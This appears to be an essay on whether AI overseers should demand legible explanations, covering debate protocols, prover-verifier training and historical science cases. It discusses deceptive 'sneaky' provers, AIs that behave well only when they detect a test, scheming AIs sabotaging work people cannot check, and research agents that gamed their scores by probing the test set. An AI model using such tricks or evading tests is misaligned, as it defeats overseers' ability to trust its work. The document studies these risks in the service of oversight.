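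Debate between AIs is attractive because people need to check only the parts of an argument that the AIs dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument that people can check may be too long to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. But for debate to expose a mistake, the critic has to know where it is.

Barnes and Christiano found that critics often can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. They call an argument *obfuscated* when both sides know its conclusion is wrong but the argument is too large for either to find the flaw. Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least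 one of these claims is false, but can't say which. If the dishonest debater divides each range into smaller ones, the honest debater still can't say which range contains a factor.

A correct argument can look almost the same to a judge as a false one. A dishonest critic can claim that a long, correct argument must have a flaw somewhere, and truthfully say that they don't know where. Checking individual steps is unlikely to reveal the difference, because every step in the correct argument is right and nearly every step in the false one is too. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

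Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with the large number would fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried by the physics questions, for which their debaters could produce false arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones. Some of the honest arguments already had about 30 parts when less than half of the argument had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single part for the honest side to win.

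An obfuscated argument would fail a strict legibility requirement because the overseer couldn't follow every step, but it can pass under the more practical rule of accepting an argument when a capable critic has found nothing wrong with it.

That rule is safer when an argument's conclusion can still be right despite a few mistakes. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only if at least a tenth of the steps are wrong. Then, if the conclusion is wrong, a judge who checks 30 steps at random has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one, however long the argument is.

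### Critics who don't have to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a new kind of debate. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.

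Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimator will be off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover's reward is proportional to that error. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. Hiding the flaw no longer helps the prover, because it has to know where the estimator is wrong.

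Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- *Soundness*: an estimator can, on average, stop a prover from profiting by giving false answers, even if the prover uses obfuscated arguments.
- *Completeness*: an honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.

*Stability* means that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

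The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the amount stays manageable if each claim has only a few subclaims. Each extra subclaim multiplies one bound on the estimator's work by about eight. The method is more efficient than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level. It therefore works well for conclusions with many separate lines of evidence, but poorly for long chains in which everything depends on every link. It rejects correct arguments that are too fragile because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

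The results also assume that people judge the final subclaims correctly. Experts can disagree about how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to the AI that people plan to release, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that this might be one of the final subclaims in safety research.

The proof itself shows how easily experts can miss an honest mistake. The earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the July 2026 revision as co-authors.

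### Training AI to be easier to check

Instead of relying on a critic, developers can try to train an AI to write answers that people can check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with their grade-school mathematics problems by training a large prover in two roles. They rewarded the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier on the prover's solutions, so later provers had to convince a verifier that had trained on more of them.

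Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as legible as the model's solutions before the training, and more of them were correct. But a model trained only to get the right answer still solved more problems. This difference is the *legibility tax*, the performance a model loses when trained to give answers that are easier to check. The researchers think they may have overestimated it, because their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Later work tries to avoid this by leaving the explanation to a separate translator.

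The results for wrong solutions were less encouraging. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which grew more subtle with each round. Unlike the small models, the people had not learned from many examples of such mistakes. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider potentially flawed. Still, it suggests that making correct answers easier to recognize doesn't automatically make wrong ones easier to reject, and keeping out deception depends on rejecting them.

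The method also requires a suitable gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When the two had equal power, the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a much stronger model's work at all.

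Every problem in the study had a known answer, so the researchers could tell which solutions to reward. When they instead rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not improve significantly, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot. Fuzzy tasks have no known answers, and a developer who rewarded convincing safety arguments without knowing which were correct could easily repeat what happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

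### Nonsense that sounds deep

Overseers who accept claims they don't understand also risk being fooled by nonsense. *The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, a post on LessWrong, points out that when listeners can't understand a speaker, they often can't tell whether the speaker knows far more than they do or is talking nonsense. They therefore look at the speaker's qualifications, confidence and ease in answering questions. A speaker can exploit this by being deliberately unintelligible. Politeness also helps the speaker, since telling someone that their theory makes no sense is much ruder than disagreeing with it.

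Experts can have the same difficulty. In 2002, rumors spread that the Bogdanov brothers had written physics papers as a hoax to expose weaknesses in peer review. The brothers defended their work, but many physicists called it nonsense, according to *Too magnificent*. The bluff doesn't require dishonesty. The LessWrong post suggests that some incomprehensible people are sincerely in awe of their own genius.

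The usual signs of expertise, such as confidence and quick answers, are even less useful with AI, because a language model can show them on almost any subject whether or not it is right. Its real successes also make its wrong answers more believable. After Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis behind Alpöge's baffling note, it became harder to dismiss a strange document from an AI just because it reads like nonsense.

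A legibility requirement is most useful against deception. If overseers sometimes accept obscure arguments because they sound advanced, and developers train AI on those decisions, the AI may learn to be obscure. Rejecting every argument they don't understand removes the reward for obscurity. To do this, overseers only have to recognize and admit that they haven't understood an argument, which is easier than finding its flaw. However, people sometimes feel they understand things they don't.

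Overseers can reject an unintelligible argument without believing that it is false. Several commenters on *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* objected that bluffing is rare, and that most speakers who can't make themselves understood are bad at explaining or have misjudged what their listeners know. If the same is true of AI, many of the arguments overseers reject will come from systems that were not trying to deceive them, and some of those arguments will be right.

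## Whether demanding an explanation keeps out real progress

In 1915, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. This explained why the edges of distant continents fit together, and why similar rocks and fossils lie on opposite sides of an ocean. Many geologists rejected the idea for about forty years, but it is now a basic part of earth science. According to the usual account, which James Trefil repeats, one of their two main objections was that nobody could think of a mechanism that could move a continent. If that is right, the geologists applied something like a legibility requirement, and it kept out a major advance.

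### Continental drift had a mechanism

The historian Naomi Oreskes thinks the usual account is false. Wegener's own suggestions for what moves the continents were weak. Discover's *Continental Drift* mentions two, the centrifugal force of the earth's rotation and the pull of the tides. But Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes a lively international debate about better ones. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive rocks drives slow currents in the earth's mantle, which carry the continents along. Many geologists read his papers, and geologists now generally accept his explanation. Opposition to continental drift continued anyway, especially in the United States.

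Oreskes attributes it to three commitments that American geologists already had:

- They thought good scientists should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have started with his theory and then looked for support.
- They had made very accurate predictions with a model in which the crust under mountains is less dense than elsewhere. Drift implied that it was thicker instead.
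- They used the present as a guide to the past, for example by inferring ancient climates from fossils. If continents moved, the present might be a poor guide.

In 1933, two geologists explained the matching fossils by proposing that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. There was no other evidence for these bridges, but American geologists widely accepted them.

Historians disagree about how good the critics' arguments were. According to Discover, many of the objections raised at a 1926 conference in New York were valid, while Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that they did not justify rejecting every version of drift. Better evidence came in the 1950s, when magnetism in old rocks suggested that continents had moved. By 1966, researchers had also found magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which showed that it was spreading.

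Wegener's critics lacked decisive evidence, and the two sides lacked shared standards, as in the dispute over Newton's gravity. But the critics understood what he was claiming. A legibility requirement would not have excluded continental drift, because geologists could judge it on its merits, even though many of them judged it wrongly.

### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s, childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed far more women in the doctors' clinic at the Vienna General Hospital than in the midwives' clinic next to it. The doctors and their students also performed autopsies. When a colleague died after cutting his finger at an autopsy, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that the body looked like those of the dead mothers. He concluded that doctors were carrying decaying matter from corpses to women in labor, and in 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

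*Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) reports that childbed fever had killed between 238 and 521 women a year in the doctors' clinic. In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, it killed 45. The death rate fell from more than 7% to 1.27%, about the same as in the midwives' clinic.

Most of Europe's leading obstetricians still rejected his theory. Kadar and Croft argue that these obstetricians found the proof inadequate. An editorial in a Paris medical journal objected that deaths might have fallen for some other reason, since epidemics of childbed fever come and go. The objection was reasonable, because in 1841 the clinic's monthly death rate had varied from under 1% to more than 22%.

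The midwives' clinic provided an answer, because an epidemic that came and went by itself should have affected both clinics. Women entered the two clinics on alternate days, which, as James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* points out, amounted to an accidental controlled trial. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, think the critics could hardly have blamed chance if they had understood why randomization matters, but medical researchers did not adopt it until the twentieth century. In that respect the case was a failure of legibility, because doctors understood the claim about dirty hands but lacked a concept they needed to weigh the evidence for it.

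Doctors had other reasons to reject Semmelweis's theory. The first published results came from 1847, when two infected patients had caused new outbreaks, and a probable arithmetic error made the earlier death rate look lower than it was. Accepting the theory would also have meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of women. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013) that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers assume, which would make the rejection less puzzling. Kadar and Croft dispute her account of the history.

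Lynøe and colleagues suggest that doctors with a modern respect for trials would have accepted Semmelweis's result if he had presented handwashing as a "black box", a procedure that works for unknown reasons. Many clinics did adopt his chlorine wash while rejecting his theory. About twenty years later, surgeons quickly accepted Joseph Lister's antiseptic spray, although he had only compared his patients with earlier ones. The spray treated the air above the wound, which suited the prevailing belief that bad air caused disease, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs had also made surgeons more receptive. It seems that an explanation can help or hinder the acceptance of a result for reasons that have little to do with whether the explanation is right.

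Sometimes a result lacks only an influential supporter. In 1753, James Lind reported giving six treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy. The pair who ate citrus fruit recovered within a week. Only two patients received citrus, but the British Navy could easily have repeated the trial. The Navy took more than forty years to start supplying citrus. Lynøe and colleagues suggest this may have been because Lind had less authority than Captain Cook, who recommended malt and sauerkraut.

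### The rejected ideas nobody remembers

The sociologist Bernard Barber surveyed such cases in a 1961 paper, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". He noted in its subtitle that this resistance had received less scrutiny than religious and ideological resistance (quoted in Lederberg, 2004). Barber traced much of it to scientists' existing theories, their ideas about proper method, and their professional standing. All three contributed to the resistance that Wegener and Semmelweis met.

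A collection of stories like this can show how good ideas get rejected, but not how often. If scientists reject 1,000 strange theories and ten turn out to be right, historians will write about the ten and mostly forget the 990 that were correctly rejected.

Hindsight also makes the evidence look better than it did at the time. An essay from Sacred Bovines objects to popular accounts that call Semmelweis's evidence "unequivocal", because this makes villains of his critics. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity are another standard example, because biologists largely overlooked his paper for 34 years. Mueller-Wille (2018) notes that some historians consider this a tragic oversight, while others think it looks like one only to people who read later discoveries back into the paper.

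### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Experiments and large samples avoid some of these problems. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a competition for research grants at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, without knowing who had written them. Scores rose with novelty at first, since a proposal needs something new, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower.

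Reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's topic were also the harshest, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more problems. The penalty for novelty was about the same whether or not the reviewer was close to the topic, which suggests that overseers can't avoid it just by finding better-qualified reviewers.

Boudreau and colleagues believe reviewers misjudge ideas outside what they know. But nobody can assign novelty at random, and the researchers could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

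Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) provide some evidence against that possibility in *Bias against novelty in science*, a study of more than a million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to unlikely pairings. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field after 14 years. But they were less likely to be among the most cited during the first three years, and they appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles.

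A 40% increase in the odds is a small absolute change when big hits are rare. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one, a highly novel paper has about a 1.4% chance. Citations measure influence rather than truth. The sample also contains only published papers. If editors hold novel papers to a higher standard, the ones they publish should be unusually good, even if novel work in general is not.

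The two studies are better evidence that experts undervalue unfamiliar ideas than that those ideas are illegible. Neither shows that reviewers failed to understand the novel work, and a paper that draws on a new combination of journals might be easier to follow than one that draws on a familiar combination.

Some ideas never reach a reviewer. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The number of papers by their former collaborators in the same areas fell by about 21%, compared with similar areas whose leading scientist had survived. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the number of these that reached the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. The newcomers mostly drew on work other than the dead scientist's.

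Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had used their power over grants and journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge these scientists. A record of rejected papers would not show the work that outsiders never submitted. Similarly, if a developer trains an AI on overseers' past decisions, strange but correct ideas may disappear before any overseer sees them.

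### What a legibility requirement lets through

Demanding explanations can keep out both deception and progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are genuine advances and 900 are flawed. Overseers accept only the arguments they find well explained, which include 60 of the genuine advances and 45 of the flawed arguments. About 57% of what they accept is genuine, compared with 10% if they had accepted everything, but they also reject 40 genuine advances.

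Now suppose the flawed arguments become more persuasive, and 30% of them pass. The overseers accept 270 flawed arguments along with the same 60 advances, so only 18% of what they accept is genuine. The requirement now gives them much less protection, and they still lose the same 40 advances.

Genuine advances may also become harder to explain. Suppose the original 100 advances included 50 familiar ones, of which 80% pass, 30 unfamiliar ones, of which half pass, and 20 very strange ones, of which a quarter pass. That gives the original 60. If a more capable AI produces 20 familiar, 40 unfamiliar and 40 very strange advances, and the pass rates stay the same, only 46 pass.

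| Situation | Genuine advances accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Share of accepted arguments that are genuine | Genuine advances lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 45 | 57% | 40 |
| Flawed arguments more persuasive | 60 | 270 | 18% | 40 |
| Genuine advances stranger | 46 | 45 | 51% | 54 |
| Both | 46 | 270 | 15% | 54 |

When the advances become stranger, overseers may not notice the change, because they have no list of the advances they missed and the share of genuine arguments among those they accept falls only from 57% to 51%. They could also lose a larger share of the value than of the advances. If each very strange advance is worth ten times as much as any other, the original overseers accept 60% of the advances but less than 40% of their total value. The novelty studies suggest that the most novel work is somewhat more likely to matter, but they don't suggest a ratio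 near ten.

These losses are in addition to any legibility tax, which makes an AI less capable of finding advances in the first place.

### How sure an overseer should be

Whether the requirement is worth its price depends on what happens when overseers make each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is right, *L* the cost of accepting a flawed claim, and *M* the cost of missing a true one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pM*. Accepting is better when

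*p* > *L*/(*L* + *M*).

If geologists adopt a harmless theory, such as continental drift, and it turns out to be wrong, some of them waste a few years. If missing a true theory is four times as bad as that, they should adopt the theory as a basis for research once it has more than a 20% chance of being right. In the original example, an argument that passes review has a 57% chance of being right, well above that threshold. Once flawed arguments become more persuasive, the chance falls to 18%, just below it.

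An argument that a powerful AI is safe to release has to meet a much higher threshold. If wrongly releasing a dangerous system would be 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe one, the argument should have at least a 99% chance of being right. No row of the table is close to that. Overseers who understand such an argument and find it convincing may still have good reason to reject it.

A legibility requirement applies the same test to every claim despite these differences, so it can be too strict for a harmless theory and not strict enough for a safety argument.

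The threshold also depends on what accepting a claim commits people to. Doctors who doubted Semmelweis had to decide both what to believe about childbed fever and whether to wash their hands. Washing took a little chlorine and some time. With about 3,500 births in the doctors' clinic in 1848, a death rate of 7% would have meant roughly 200 more deaths than occurred. A doctor who gave Semmelweis only a 1% chance of being right should have washed. The Paris editorial applied a standard of proof that suited a theory of disease but was far too strict for such an easy precaution. Studying a strange theory, as Feyerabend recommended, likewise usually commits people to much less than acting on it does.

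In practice, overseers can only guess at *p*, *L* and *M*. Estimating *p* is hardest when they don't understand the claim, because they have to rely on evidence such as the AI's record on other questions, and a deceptive AI could build up a good record before misleading them. *L* should also include the harm from rewarding obscurity, which affects later arguments too.

### True warnings that nobody can explain

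A legibility requirement makes overseers more cautious about claims that a system is safe, since rejecting such a claim usually keeps the system from being released. But it makes them less cautious about warnings, since the release usually goes ahead when a warning is rejected.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) considers warnings that come from looking inside a model. Suppose researchers train a component to report the model's predictions honestly. It reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that these are unlikely to be accidental. People ask how the action would cause harm, but they still can't see how after hearing the explanation.

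Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubts that this would persuade the relevant people to do anything drastic, such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. It expects that convincing evidence must "bottom out in some sort of behavioral evidence" that many people can understand. This is a prediction about what will convince people, and the warning could be correct even if it doesn't convince them.

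Researchers might use evidence from inside a model to find behavioral evidence, such as a request that makes the model do something plainly terrible. They would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because enough searching may make almost any model look bad. AIs that debate each other might also help people see why an action is harmful. But Redwood Research thinks some actions could be too subtle for even a good debate to explain, and a misaligned AI could then get away with them.

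Good behavior is much weaker evidence of safety than bad behavior is of danger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyzes models that can tell when someone is testing them. A safe model and one that behaves well only when it detects a test can produce the same results. If overseers dismiss every warning that lacks behavioral evidence, a model of the second kind that recognizes all their tests will always pass.

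Accepting every unexplained warning would also be a mistake. False alarms do harm, and a deceptive AI could raise one to get overseers to shut down a rival system or abandon a useful safety measure.

The decision rule suggests matching the response to the strength of the warning. In the original invented example, the overseers rejected 895 arguments, 40 of which were right, so a rejected argument still had about a 4.5% chance of being right. Suppose an unexplained warning has the same chance of being right, and ignoring a true one would do 100 units of harm. Delaying a week for further tests does one unit of harm. If the tests would reveal the danger, a delay is justified when the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being right, so the overseers should delay. Scrapping the model would do 50 units of harm if the warning were false, so it is justified only when that chance is above 33%,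 and they should not scrap it yet.

Most of Redwood Research's suggestions are of the less demanding kind. If staff believe the warning, they could change how they monitor the model, and researchers could use the detector to study ways of removing misalignment. A company could also commit to a particular response before anyone knows which model the detector will flag.

### Delayed or lost

A defender of the legibility requirement can reply that it delays most advances without destroying them. Geologists accepted continental drift once they had better evidence, three scientists independently rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900, and highly novel papers tend to catch up in citations from their fourth year. AI could make the delay much shorter. Experts needed less than two weeks to understand an AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

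This reply greatly changes the decision rule. Suppose a theory would be worth 10 units a year for 50 years, and wrongly accepting it would do 20 units of harm. If rejecting it loses it forever, *M* is 500, and overseers should accept it if it has more than about a 4% chance of being right. If rejecting it only delays it by two years, *M* is 20, and the threshold rises to 50%. It makes sense to wait for an explanation when one will probably arrive soon and the delay matters little.

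But Boudreau and colleagues cite research showing that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. Many of these proposals were probably weak, but nobody knows how many. An AI can keep resubmitting an idea without getting discouraged, as long as someone keeps asking it to.

Delay can also do serious harm even when the idea survives. After Semmelweis left Vienna in 1850, his successors at the doctors' clinic practiced handwashing only half-heartedly. In 1854, before germ theory was accepted, the death rate among the women there reached 9.1%.

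Delays add up when advances depend on each other. If ten advances each build on the previous one, and overseers need six months to understand each before the AI may use it, the last will arrive five years late. Ten unrelated advances that different overseers study at the same time would each be only six months late.

A warning about an AI system also has a deadline. If overseers understand it only a month after the company releases the system, they can still learn from it, but they may be too late to prevent the harm.

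## What overseers can ask for when an explanation fails

Overseers who have to decide before they understand an AI's argument can look for other evidence that it is right. For example, they can test whether the idea works or find out how far to trust the AI that proposed it. This evidence may be enough for a reasonable decision, even though it won't make the argument legible.

### Testing by results

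*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic judged AI agents' research by its results. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better methods of *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a capable model on the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for human overseers, and the strong one for a future AI smarter than they are.

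The agents tried to raise a score called *performance gap recovered*. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on the correct answers. If the strong model trains on the weak model's answers instead and gets 65% right, it has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, for a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

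The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, who worked for much longer and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the full account of the experiment, acknowledges that unlimited scoring made the test set more like practice material.

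The agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not practiced on. It scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, about twice the best human-tuned score for code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made matters worse on code. When Anthropic tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78.)

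The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Others ran the code to see whether it worked. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set, and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten.

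The researchers were able to disqualify these results because they understood what the agents had done. A trick that nobody understood might have looked like a discovery. Anthropic uses "alien science" to describe a future in which AI systems' ideas are very hard for people to verify, or contain flaws that people struggle to spot.

So far the agents' ideas are understandable, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. They describe one idea, Overlap Density, as alien. It is surprising but easy to explain. The method scores training examples by how well the weak model's answer fits the way the strong model groups similar examples, then discards the lower-scoring half. Wen and colleagues expect less intelligible ideas if developers reward agents only for results, and science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".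 They suggest training agents to be legible, though this could reduce the agents' performance, an effect known as a legibility tax.

### A stricter test on ten faults

In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults of language models. To make cheating harder, they hid the test questions from the agents and, for each fault, kept back a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for every fault. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap to a perfect score. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

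The human comparison group was 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The scoring disadvantaged anyone with only one attempt. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by multiplying the results and taking a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark caused the zero and try again.

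The check on other abilities could miss real losses. A method failed only if the model's score fell by more than chance could explain, which meant roughly 11 to 13 points with a few hundred questions per test. The winning methods for five faults passed even though they lowered the score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops might be chance, but the score fell for all ten faults, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely and independent.

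Chen and colleagues also tested a situation closer to that of an overseer less capable than the AI. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but an AI conducted the audit, so any fault it tended to overlook would not have affected either score.

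### Where results run out

Both studies used problems that researchers could score. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare fault may have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. There is also no obvious way to score answers to a question such as "Does this new framework capture everything we should worry about?" Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually start inventing their own measures of alignment. A subtle flaw in one of these measures could lead to errors in every later project that used it.

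Results also help less when a failed test would be a disaster. Carlsmith argues that this doesn't make evidence useless, since people often predict behavior they have never tested. Before you hand a friend a butcher knife, you can be confident that he won't stab you. That is fair, but your confidence depends on the friend being much the same person with a knife as without one. An AI with its first real chance to seize power might be in a situation quite unlike any of its tests.

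Even realistic tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. That rate would be fine for a recipe assistant, but not for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic.

### Trusting the source

Someone who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can work through the physics, or find out who wrote it and how reviewers checked it. Carlsmith calls the first *output-focused* evaluation and the second *process-focused*. Most real evaluations combine them. A detective might believe a suspect's alibi partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent so many consistent details. A superintelligent suspect could invent them easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

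Carlsmith's plan for automating alignment research depends on how well people can evaluate different kinds of work. They evaluate it best when the goal is to raise a number, less well in normal science, and worst in conceptual research. These categories are based on how people can check an idea, not how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research, because people could test it with experiments and mathematics.

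The plan has three main steps:

1. Get AI systems to do empirical alignment research, which people can check.
2. Use them to run a huge number of experiments on ways of evaluating AI and its work.
3. Use the methods that prove reliable to decide which AI systems to trust with conceptual research.

Carlsmith suggests an experiment in which physicists who don't know string theory would use an AI to work out recent string theory results that weren't in the AI's training data. Comparing their answers with the published ones would show whether the method lets people judge work beyond their own expertise. In another suggested experiment, researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them could find them with AI help.

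Other experiments would study the AI itself. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model at level 1 and see how well it does at level 2. That gives them some evidence about level 3. Researchers could also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

The most serious objection is that a scheming AI could do excellent work wherever people can check it and sabotage the rest. If a schemer would produce the same thousand good papers as an honest researcher, those papers don't change the odds that the AI is scheming. Carlsmith accepts that evidence from behavior fails in this case and offers three responses. The first AI systems able to do this research might not scheme, researchers might detect or prevent scheming, or people might use the AI only for work they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds the last option frightening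 and thinks it suits empirical research much better than conceptual research.

An honest AI could still be good at physics and bad at judging safety arguments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over to it. Success at levels 1 and 2 is evidence about level 3 only if the levels differ mainly in difficulty. Conceptual safety research may require a different kind of judgement, for which training on checkable problems gives little practice.

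Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standard an AI should meet. Carlsmith replies that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the conclusion. That agreement might be enough to train an AI to do respectable philosophy, but an overseer still wouldn't know from it whether to accept a particular safety argument.

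Carlsmith's plan aims for AI systems that match the best human experts, who could presumably explain their ideas to other experts. The plan helps less with an advance that no expert can follow. Overseers might then have to rely on a trusted AI to check a more capable one, which checks the next. If each of ten such steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 60%.

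Another reason for optimism is that companies want AI systems that do good biology and devise good business strategies. That work is often hard to evaluate too, so companies have a strong incentive to solve the general problem of evaluation. But Carlsmith notes that they might solve it too late to help with alignment, and that mistakes in other fields usually do less harm.

### Teaching the overseer

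An overseer who can't follow an AI's explanation might still learn something useful from it. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A *weak* learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would from studying the data alone.

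To check whether an explanation meets Michie's last standard, researchers can give one group the data and another the machine's explanation, then test both groups on new cases. Nobody has to decide whether the explanation seems clear. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems doing science should aim to meet this standard, and notes that different scientists may need different explanations.

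Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first experimental test of the idea in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using a program that learns logical rules from examples. The rule was the family relation "grandparent", disguised as a relation in a made-up branch of chemistry. People could not work out the rule from the examples, but they could apply the program's definition correctly to new cases.

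This shows that people can use a rule they failed to discover. It is weaker evidence that they can learn new concepts, because everyone in the study already knew what a grandparent was. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves are better evidence of that, although they improved only modestly.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students to read short logic programs that defined family relations without naming them. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations, but adding a term for "parent" reduces this to three. The shorter version helped students only slightly, and only in some conditions.

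Recognizing the relation seemed to matter more. Students who correctly named the relation "ancestor" answered 5.8 of 7 questions about it on average, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong name. Students who understood a program would do better at both tasks, so this doesn't show that the name itself helped. But it suggests asking overseers to explain a new concept in their own words before relying on their judgement of it.

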